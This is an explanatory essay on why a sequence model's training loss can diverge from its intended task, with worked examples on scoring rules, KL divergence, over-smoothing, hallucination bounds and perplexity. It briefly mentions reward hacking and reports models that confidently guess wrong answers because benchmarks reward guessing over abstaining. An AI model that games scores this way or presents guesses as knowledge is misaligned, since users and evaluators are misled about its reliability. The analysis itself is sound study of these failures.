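# When the training loss is only a proxy: how generative sequence models score well and still fail the task, and how to design against it

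## Next-step prediction and the task it stands in for

A generative sequence model is a program that produces data one element after another. The elements may be words or fragments of words (tokens), the notes of a melody, the poses of a moving body, the frames of a video or the commands sent to a robot. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known example. Developers usually begin training by collecting a large stock of recorded sequences and adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts each element well from the elements before it.

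A composer wants a good melody, and a driver wants a route that reaches the address. Few people want predictions of recorded data for their own sake. The intended task is whatever the designer wants the outputs to achieve, even if no one can measure it directly. Next-step prediction is a proxy for that task, a measurable objective that the designer optimises in its place.

### From whole sequences to single steps

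Take melodies with only two notes, high (H) and low (L). A sequence model assigns a probability to every possible melody. Nobody can store these probabilities in a table, because there are already about 10^15 melodies of fifty notes. The chain rule of probability gets round the difficulty by splitting the probability of a whole sequence into next-step probabilities:

$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1) \times P(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$

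The bar means "given". Suppose a source of melodies starts on H or L with equal probability, then repeats the previous note with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The melody HHL has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The chain rule is exact and holds for any distribution over sequences, including the writings of people who plan far ahead. It therefore guarantees that, for any behaviour, some next-step predictor reproduces it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, treat this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. However, the rule does not guarantee that training will find such a predictor.

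### Log loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For discrete data this is usually log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, measured in nats. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.8 to the note repeating and 0.2 to it switching. The loss is 0.223 if the note repeated and 1.609 if it switched. The loss is 0 if the model gave the correct note a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave that note a probability of 0.

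For HHL the three losses add up to 2.53 nats, an average of 0.842 per note. The total equals minus the natural logarithm of 0.08, because logarithms turn the chain rule's product into a sum. Minimizing the average log loss therefore means making the recorded sequences as probable as possible under the model, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average log loss, or cross-entropy. Perfect prediction has perplexity 1, and guessing between two equally likely notes has perplexity 2. HHL has perplexity 2.32, which is worse than guessing, even though the model matches the source exactly. The melody switches once in two transitions, more often than the source usually does. Over long melodies, the average log loss settles at 0.500 nats and the perplexity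 at 1.65. No model can do better in the long run, because 0.500 nats is the source's entropy, a measure of its own randomness.

Now take a second model that gives a repeat only 0.6. Its long-run loss is 0.592. The excess of 0.092 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data:

$0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092$

If the two distributions change places, the result is 0.105, so the order matters. Training on log loss puts the data first, which affects what an imperfect model ends up producing. In general

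expected log loss = entropy of the data + KL(data, model)

and only the last term depends on the model. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, spells out how this divergence splits along the chain rule into one divergence per context, each weighted by how often the context occurs. A context that hardly ever comes up in the recordings hardly moves the total.

Nobody knows the entropy of real music or text, unlike that of the toy source, so a designer who sees a loss of 0.592 cannot tell whether the model's error accounts for 0.092 of it, all of it, or none.

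### Why honest probabilities score best

Log loss is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The idea grew out of weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

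The table shows the expected penalty for different forecasts of the probability that the next note repeats, when the true probability is 0.8. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a repeat, 0 for a switch). The naive penalty in the last column is one minus the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Naive penalty |
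|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.200 | 0.440 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.206 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at a forecast of 0.8. The naive penalty keeps falling as the forecast grows more extreme, so a model trained on it would drift towards forecasts of certainty.

Log loss has a further advantage for sequences. It is the only proper scoring rule, up to rescaling, that depends only on the probability of what occurred, so computing it doesn't require a sum over the enormous number of sequences that did not occur. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that other rules become usable when applied at each step instead of to the whole sequence. A model that matches every next-step distribution also matches the distribution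 of whole sequences, by the chain rule.

Properness guarantees where the expected loss is lowest, but it guarantees much less about how models that fall short of that minimum are ranked. In the table, log loss ranks the forecast of 0.6 above the forecast of 0.99, while the Brier score ranks them in the opposite order. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that such disagreements persist even with infinite data. They also seem to matter in practice. Shao and colleagues replaced log loss with the Brier score or a third proper rule, changed no other settings, and got substantially better translations and summaries in some experiments. The replacement could not have made a difference if every model had reached the minimum that the rules share.

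### Teacher forcing and free running

The same model can run in two ways. In teacher forcing, it predicts each step from the true earlier steps. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces this method to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Suppose the recording goes HHLL. The model predicts the third note from HH, then predicts the fourth from HHL, whatever it predicted for the third. In free running, which is how people use the finished model, it continues from the notes it has drawn itself. If it draws H as the third note, it must predict the fourth from HHH.

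Nearly all training on next-step loss uses teacher forcing. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a study of time-series forecasting, gives the usual reason: a model converges noticeably faster when it is given correct inputs, because early in training its own predictions contain mistakes that accumulate when fed back as inputs.

The next-step loss is appealing partly because the recording already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. It also yields a thousand scored predictions from a melody of a thousand notes, whereas a listener might give a single verdict on the whole. And because the score is proper, its expected value is lowest exactly when the model matches the data distribution.

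### Where the gap opens

The proxy gap is the difference between how well a model scores on the training loss and how well its outputs do the intended task. It can arise in four places.

Matching the data distribution may not be the goal. A model that perfectly matches a collection of amateur melodies will write amateur melodies. In Aboulalaâ's phrase, high probability means "typical, not correct". *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, describes this problem in summaries of Reddit posts. It notes that the likelihood objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym than the human summary used, and that it trains a model to assign probability to bad human summaries as well as good ones.

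A trained model may fail to match the data distribution because no setting of its parameters can match it exactly. Statisticians call this misspecification, and Aboulalaâ considers it the normal condition of language models. In other cases, a good setting exists but training doesn't find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan used teacher forcing to train Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, to find paths through simple star-shaped graphs. The models failed to learn the task even though it has an easy solution.

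The model may also be used under conditions that differ from those in training. A motion model trained only on recorded walking must continue from its own slightly wrong pose once it runs freely. This mismatch is known as exposure bias.

Finally, the output may depend on the decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into a sequence. A perfect copy of the two-note source that always plays the more probable note will repeat one note forever, while the source switches after five notes on average.

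A model that doesn't match the data distribution has a higher loss than one that does, though the designer may not be able to tell how much higher. In the other three places, a gap between the loss and performance on the task can open even when the loss is as low as possible.

Low perplexity in generated text is not a reliable sign of factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a privacy-preserving kind that limits how much any one training record can influence the model. The privately trained models often wrote text with lower average perplexity, but the ordinary model had a higher average FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy, across topics. These perplexities were measured on the models' own output, so they indicate fluency, not loss on unseen data.

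Veličković and colleagues studied copying a string of bits, a task where success does not depend on anyone's judgement of quality. They proved, for a broad class of Transformers that always output the likelier bit, that a model which copies some endless string with complete certainty must fail on other, ever longer strings, even as its average log loss on those strings approaches zero. In their experiments, one string was all zeros and the other was all zeros except for a final 1. Getting only that last bit wrong has little effect on the average loss over a long string.

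### How this differs from overfitting

An overfitted model scores well on its training data and badly on new data, by the same measure. For example, a model that has memorised one recording of the two-note source reaches a perplexity near 1 on that recording and does badly on the next one. The designer can detect this by computing the loss on held-back recordings, and can often fix it with more data. Neither step does much about a proxy gap, because the designer is still using the same loss on recordings from the same source.

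*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) uses two image models to show that a model can have good samples without a low log loss, and a low log loss without good samples. The first is a lookup table of training images, which produces excellent samples but has a terrible log loss on unseen images. The second draws from a good model 1 per cent of the time and produces noise the other 99 per cent, so nearly all its samples are worthless. Yet its loss on unseen images is at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats per image higher than the good model's, while competing models can differ by thousands of nats. For a melody of a thousand notes, the same increase would be less than 0.005 nats per note.

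Theis and colleagues also show that the noisy mixture can fill in the missing part of a real image almost as well as the good model, because the visible part makes it overwhelmingly likely that the image came from the good component. The mixture is therefore useless for one task and fine for another at the same loss, so a proxy gap always depends on the task. They conclude that a generative model has to be evaluated on the application it was built for.

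### Does a loss represent a goal at all?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a loss function does not need to represent a goal, and that expecting it to do so leads people astray. He rejects the view, suggested by the word "proxy", that the loss is a flawed statement of what the designer wants and that a more faithful statement would give a better model. The loss supplies gradients that each change the network a little, and the accumulated changes determine how the network behaves on inputs it has never met. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer does not value lifted paws.

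Turner mainly argues against the plan of writing down an objective that captures human wishes and then getting an advanced AI agent to care about that objective and nothing else. But his point about losses applies more widely. If he is right, we cannot say that a language model "wants" a low loss, or infer what a trained network will do from the minimum of its loss. Properness describes where the loss function has its minimum, but an actual training run stops somewhere else. In the path-finding experiment, the minimum was exactly right and the network did not reach it. A low loss also does not settle how a network works inside. Turner's later post *2025 era reward hacking* makes the related point that different motivations can produce identical behaviour.

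Loss and task performance can diverge whether or not the network has goals, because they are two different assessments of the model. A weaker claim, about selection, also assumes nothing about goals. Gradient steps lower the loss on the training data, so errors that add a lot to the loss tend to disappear, while errors that add almost nothing can stay. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* states a general version of this claim for AI motivations under reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is that the patterns likely to emerge are those whose behaviour gets them selected. For next-step prediction this is a tendency, and the architecture, data and course of training can all override it.

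On this reading, "proxy" describes how the designer uses a number. Turner's dog example even suggests keeping the proxy for training, because the best quantity to train on may differ from the task. This works as long as the designer does not also use that quantity to decide whether the dog is standing.

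## Working out what the lowest possible loss would produce

A designer can check a training loss before training by asking what a model with the lowest possible loss would output. The check assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, so it leaves out everything that can go wrong during training. If the imagined model fails the intended task, more data and longer training will bring the real model closer to the same failure.

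### Squared error leads to the average

Models of continuous quantities, such as pixel brightness, joint angles or steering commands, often output a single number. Designers often train them on squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the recorded value. For a prediction $a$ and an outcome $Y$ with mean $m$,

expected squared error = variance of $Y$ + $(m - a)^2$

Only the last term depends on the prediction. The best prediction is therefore the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that can follow the given context.

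Suppose the recorded drivers all meet a tree in the middle of a track. Half steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1), and nothing earlier in the recording reveals which they will do. A prediction of +1 is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its expected squared error is 2, as it is for −1. A prediction of 0 is off by 1 every time, so its expected squared error is 1. The model with the lowest loss therefore drives into the tree, which no recorded driver did. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because every prediction from −1 to +1 then has an expected error of 1, so 0 scores as well as steering left or right.

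The same arithmetic blurs video. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the frame with the lowest squared error shows two half-transparent balls. If the ball could roll anywhere, that frame shows a smear. Speech synthesis has the same problem. People can say a sentence with many different pitch patterns, and a synthesizer that produces their average sounds flat and muffled. Engineers call this over-smoothing.

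An average can also be what the designer wants. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand doesn't have to look like the demand on any real day.

### Outputs that can express a choice

Log loss is instead lowest when the model matches the data distribution. Suppose the driving model outputs a probability for each of the commands left, straight and right. The lowest loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, reached when these probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Every command sampled from this model is one that a real driver used.

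Dividing a continuous range into classes like this is called discretisation. WaveNet, DeepMind's 2016 model of raw audio, used 256 classes for the level of each audio sample. Discretisation introduces some rounding error. The classes also have no built-in order, so the model has to learn from the data that level 100 is next to level 101.

A mixture output avoids the rounding. The network outputs several bell curves (Gaussians), each with its own centre, width and weight. Two narrow curves at −1 and +1 would describe the drivers well. The designer has to choose the number of curves, and training can become unstable because the log loss falls without limit as a curve narrows onto a value that recurs exactly in the data.

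The shape of the output distribution matters more than the name of the loss. Squared error is, up to constants, the log loss of a model that outputs a single Gaussian of fixed width. If the designer also lets the model learn the width, the best fit to the steering data is a Gaussian with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. Sampling commands from this Gaussian is hardly better than always using its centre, since only about one sample in ten lands within 0.1 of a command that a driver gave.

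### When no setting of the model fits

Giving each number a flexible distribution is not enough if the model draws several numbers independently of each other. Suppose the data consist of the sequences "aa" and "bb", half each, and the model must choose its two symbols independently. If it chooses "a" with probability $p$ in the first position and $q$ in the second, then

$KL(data, model) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1/2}{pq} + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1/2}{(1-p)(1-q)}$

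The loss is lowest at $p = q = 0.5$, where it equals ln 2. The resulting model produces "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" equally often, so half its output never occurs in the data.

Researchers call this direction, with the data first, forward KL. Reverse KL puts the model first, so it averages over what the model produces. It is infinite if the model ever produces "ab" or "ba", because those sequences have probability 0 in the data. The only two models that avoid this are the one that always produces "aa" and the one that always produces "bb". Each has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.5), which is again ln 2.

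| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Output never found in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" with probability 0.5 in each position | 0.693 | infinite | 50% |
| "a" with probability 0.9 in each position | 1.715 | infinite | 18% |
| always "aa" | infinite | 0.693 | 0% |

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing real data, but it only lightly penalizes unrealistic samples, as Theis and colleagues showed with an image model whose samples were mostly noise.

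A next-step model that is given the first symbol can handle "aa" and "bb". The problem returns when the model isn't given the information that determines the next element, or can't use it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of…" as after "He lost it and was completely out of…". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it gets at least half of its completions wrong.

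Modern models see far more context but are still misspecified, so with unlimited data, training leads to the available model closest to the data distribution in forward KL. Aboulalaâ argues that the direction of the KL divergence determines how the model treats improbable sequences, and therefore how prone it is to making things up.

### The case against maximum likelihood

In *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) concluded that designers should not use maximum likelihood if all they want is realistic samples. He was looking for an alternative to scheduled sampling, which shows a model some of its own outputs during training.

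Huszár assumes that a person finds a sample natural if it has a high probability under their expectations, and that these expectations match the data distribution. The designer then wants outputs that are probable under the data distribution. This aim alone would favour a model that endlessly repeats the single most probable sequence, so Huszár also rewards variety, measured by the entropy of the model's outputs. Maximising the two together is exactly equivalent to minimising reverse KL.

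The variety term is the weakest part of the derivation. Someone who sees one sample at a time would be satisfied with a model that always produces "aa", so Huszár had to add variety as a separate goal, and a designer could give it a different weight.

Reverse KL is also impractical, as Huszár acknowledges. Computing it requires the true probability of every sequence the model generates, which nobody knows. If the designer uses the recordings themselves as the data distribution, every new sequence has a probability of 0 and therefore an infinite loss. Huszár proposed a family of measures between forward and reverse KL. Designers could approximate these with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the model's outputs from real data. But he did not know how to apply this to discrete data such as text.

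Both directions of the KL divergence have their minimum at the data distribution, so the choice between them matters only to the extent that the model cannot match the data. Huszár's argument probably applied more strongly to the recurrent networks of 2015 than to today's far more flexible models. Which error is worse also depends on the task. A composer who picks the best of a hundred drafts can discard bad ones but can't pick a kind of melody that the model never produces. For a robot that acts on its first sample, a bad output is worse than a missing kind of output.

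### Perfect imitation of unsuitable data

Suppose 70 per cent of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular misconception. The model with the lowest log loss repeats it 70 per cent of the time. If the decoding rule always picks the most probable answer, the model repeats the misconception every time.

Two papers from 2021 found this pattern in language models. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the programming model Codex and found that it wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained correct code, even when it was also told to write correct code. The gap grew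 with model size. Log loss favours this behaviour because, in recorded programs, buggy code is more likely after buggy code than after correct code.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since developers no longer rely on prediction alone. Kalai and colleagues classify imitated errors as "garbage in, garbage out", and say that later training stages reduce some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They mainly study a different kind of error, which arises even when the data contains no errors.

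### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good predictors will hallucinate even if every statement in their training data is true.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of this kind, and 2,000 of them occur only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements seen once, here 20 per cent, as the probability that the next statement from the same source will be new. A model that matches the source must therefore give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements that it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber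 the true ones, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. In general

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities for statements and the frequencies of those statements in the data, measured after grouping statements with similar model probabilities. The small terms shrink as the data grow and as the ratio of false to true statements rises. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt.

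The bound explains invented lunches better than it explains invented references. A published article is usually listed in several places, such as its author's website and CV, so few references occur only once in the training data. There is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The same is true of arithmetic, where a rule determines the answers to unseen problems. Language models were still notorious for inventing references, so Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity.

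Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts were repeated. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the previous one, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The hallucination rate could stay below the share of facts seen only once because miscalibration also rose.

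### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to other errors by linking generation to a simpler problem, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the data and half are errors chosen at random. Anyone can use a language model to take this test, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

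rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − $V/E$ − $\delta$

Here $V$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the data give to statements above the threshold.

The factor of 2 arises because each error makes up $1/(2E)$ of the test, but the model generates any error it puts above the threshold with a probability of more than $1/E$. Valid statements that fall below the threshold also count as mistakes on the test. When $\delta$ is small, the model gives roughly the right total probability to everything below the threshold. Valid statements there can receive only a little of that probability, so the rest must go to errors.

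Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the data. Of the 365 possible statements about it, one is true. A model with no information minimises its expected log loss by giving each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every statement as an error, so it is wrong on the half of the test that is true. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 per cent.

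Log loss tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gives the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, it could lower its loss by scaling all their probabilities by the same factor and adjusting the rest to compensate. So a model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment is not at a minimum of the loss when $\delta$ is large.

The inequality also covers errors caused by a poor model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models receive text as multi-letter tokens, which makes letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

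Some systems can still avoid hallucination. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly, with a large $\delta$. Avoiding falsehoods conflicts with staying close to the optimum of log loss, and developers can move a model away from that optimum in later training.

### Grading that rewards guesses

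Kalai and colleagues also tried to explain why hallucinations persist after this later training. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores 0. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other, WildBench, gave partial credit.

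*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

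A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this ranking. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability $c$ of being correct then has an expected score of

$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$

which is above 0 only if $c$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −56.2. Both would have done better to decline every question.

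Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They tested this "open rubric" in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple safeguard against hallucination. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the models were scored on ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered all four scores, and Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26.

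The safeguard also raised scores when the stated penalty was zero, but it did so by choosing the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard. It did not involve training any model under the new rules, so it doesn't show how much hallucination they would remove.

### Replies to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that hallucination is a problem of incentives. They argue that a Transformer only continues patterns in text, with no access to the world and no internal state that corresponds to not knowing something, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. They propose an external checker that compares each answer with a structured store of facts and blocks any it cannot confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, the checker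 blocked every false answer.

This result supports external checking but provides little evidence about incentives, because a checker that already has the right answers will block wrong ones whatever caused them. The claim that abstention cannot track ignorance also fits poorly with the SimpleQA results, where GPT-5-mini declined most questions and made far fewer errors than o4-mini while getting almost as many right. The four models in the open-rubric experiment also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. Ackermann and Emanuilov attack a stronger claim than OpenAI made. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation, and the mathematical results trace their origin to pretraining.

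*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes a more modest objection. It accepts that abstention and better calibration help, but points out that a model that says "I don't know" has still failed to answer, and its knowledge of the world is still incomplete. Search tools can fill some of the gaps, though a model may still misread what it finds or fail to resolve a conflict between sources.

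Another open question is how much each cause contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate them experimentally. The paper proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real matters with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each differs.

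### Choosing a remedy

The designer can filter bad examples out of the data. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of texts answer the question wrongly. If an automatic quality filter keeps 80 per cent of the correct texts and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, correct texts make up 24 of the 31 per cent that remain, so a perfect imitator of the filtered data is right 77 per cent of the time instead of 30. However, the filter also removes more than two thirds of the texts, and the model loses everything they could have taught it about grammar or unrelated facts.

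The designer can instead keep all the texts, label each one as good or poor, and ask the finished model for a good one. If the same filter supplies the labels, the optimum is again 77 per cent, and the model still learns from the poor texts. The result is only as reliable as the labels. The rest of the prompt can also push the model towards poor text, as buggy code did with Codex even when the prompt asked for correct code. An instruction is weaker than a label, though, because ordinary training data doesn't guarantee that correct code follows it.

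Neither method helps much with facts that appear only once. According to Kalai and colleagues, most hallucinations would remain even if the corpus had no errors and included many examples of "I don't know". Heavy filtering could increase hallucinations if it removes repetitions of true facts.

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately repeated a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training. In one model, T5-Small, this cut the hallucination rate by about 40 per cent. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, which moved it away from the optimum of log loss and towards the cautious behaviour that reverse KL favours. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts levelled off, whereas under ordinary training it kept improving slowly. In two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end increased hallucination, and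 repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

The remedy for blurred or averaged outputs is to change the output distribution. A discretised or mixture output solves the problem for a single number. If several numbers depend on each other, the model also has to generate them one after another or represent their joint distribution in some other way, which usually makes it slower or harder to train.

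Credit for abstaining suits tasks in which a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The designer can build it into a test, or into the later training that replaces next-step loss with a reward. In both cases, someone has to choose how confident the model must be before it answers, because users rarely say. The choice depends on how much harm an error could do, since an invented capacity limit for a lift can be dangerous while an invented expansion of an acronym is a nuisance.

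## Finding out what an average loss hides

Real models don't reach the lowest possible loss, so designers compare them by how close they get, usually by averaging the log loss over every step of the held-out recordings. A model can score very well on this average and still fail at the one step that matters.

### One decisive token among a thousand

Suppose a written solution to a problem has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 are routine and one gives the answer. Two models predict the tokens as follows.

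| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each routine token | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Total loss on routine tokens | 1.00 | 10.04 |
| Loss on the answer | 4.61 | 0.11 |
| Mean loss per token | 0.0056 | 0.0101 |

Model A's mean loss is little more than half of model B's. If there are only two possible answers, model A gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, model A writes 999 correct tokens and the wrong answer, while model B gets every token right. Model A's mean loss would still be lower than model B's even if model A gave the right answer a probability of only 0.0002.

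The ranking correctly reflects how probable each model makes the exact recording. If the models sample their tokens, A reproduces all 1,000 with probability 0.0037 and B with probability 0.00004. But most users want the right answer and don't mind different wording.

An error on the answer has more influence when a model is trained on this average than when models are ranked by it. A typical model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a recorded token has probability $p$, the gradient of the log loss pushes its score up with a strength of $1 - p$. For model A, this strength is 0.99 for the answer and 0.001 for each routine token, so the push on the answer is about as strong as the pushes on all the routine tokens together. However, a strong push doesn't help if the model cannot work out the answer, as happened on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped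 graphs.

Training loss can also fall without the model becoming more knowledgeable. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, the loss fell steadily as the language model GPT-J trained on Wikipedia articles under a strict privacy setting. But afterwards, on average, 31.6 per cent of its claims about recent AI topics were correct, compared with 32.9 per cent before this training and 37.7 per cent after ordinary training. The small drop from 32.9 to 31.6 per cent may be noise.

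### Where the cost of a bad mixture falls

The image model that produces noise 99 per cent of the time is an extreme case of a failure at one step. Theis and colleagues derive the limit of 4.61 nats on its extra loss as follows, where $p$ is the good model, $q$ the noise and $x$ a sample:

$-\ln[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \le -\ln[0.01\,p(x)] = -\ln p(x) + \ln 100$

The inequality holds because the noise can only add probability. In a language model built this way, nearly all of the extra loss would fall on the first token. Suppose the good model assigns the recorded first token a probability of 0.1, and the noise assigns each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. The mixture then assigns the recorded token a probability of about 0.00102, so its loss on that token is 4.59 nats higher. After that, the mixture treats the recorded text as very likely to come from the good component, so its losses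 are almost the same as the good model's. In free running, the model has no recorded text to condition on, so 99 texts in 100 are noise.

Good samples are equally weak evidence of a low loss, as the lookup table of training images showed. Theis and colleagues add that replacing the noise in the mixture with stored images makes 99 per cent of its samples look real, with the same limit on the extra loss.

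### Why confident copying guarantees some errors

These models are artificial, but the copying theorem of Veličković and colleagues shows that standard Transformers can hide errors in the same way. The theorem builds on a 2025 result by Pasten and colleagues for Transformers with "compact" position embeddings, a condition that most of the common methods for encoding token position meet. Such a model makes nearly the same predictions for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions.

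Suppose we flip one bit in a string that the model copies confidently at every length. If the string is long enough, that bit is too small a fraction of the input to affect the output, so the model still writes the original string and gets one bit wrong. The theorem assumes that numerical safeguards keep every probability above some tiny minimum, which limits the loss on that bit. Its contribution to the average loss therefore shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer. If the model gives each correct bit of the original a probability of at least 0.99, its average loss on the altered string eventually falls to about 0.01 nats or less.

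The theorem assumes greedy decoding, but a similar argument works for random sampling if the model is confident enough that it is unlikely to pick a wrong symbol by chance anywhere in the string. The theorem doesn't give the length at which copying fails, so Veličković and colleagues tested a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Google's general-purpose language model Gemma 3 4B. As the string of zeros and the string ending in a 1 grew longer, each model's predictions and average losses for the two strings converged, while the probability of the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisier because the model counts badly and sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its turn too early.

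### Measuring only the tokens that need the context

Long documents pose the same problem in practice, because a model can predict most of their tokens from the few lines before each one. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that perplexity may reflect only this local skill. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number in a long list of lines, to examine the problem. In two models, perplexity on the digits of the answer closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the stock phrase around the answer had almost no relation to it.

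Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the important tokens. A strong model predicts every token twice, once from the whole preceding text and once from only the nearest part of it (4,096 tokens in the main experiments). A token counts as a key token if

$\ln p_{long} - \ln p_{short} > 2$ and $\ln p_{long} > -2$

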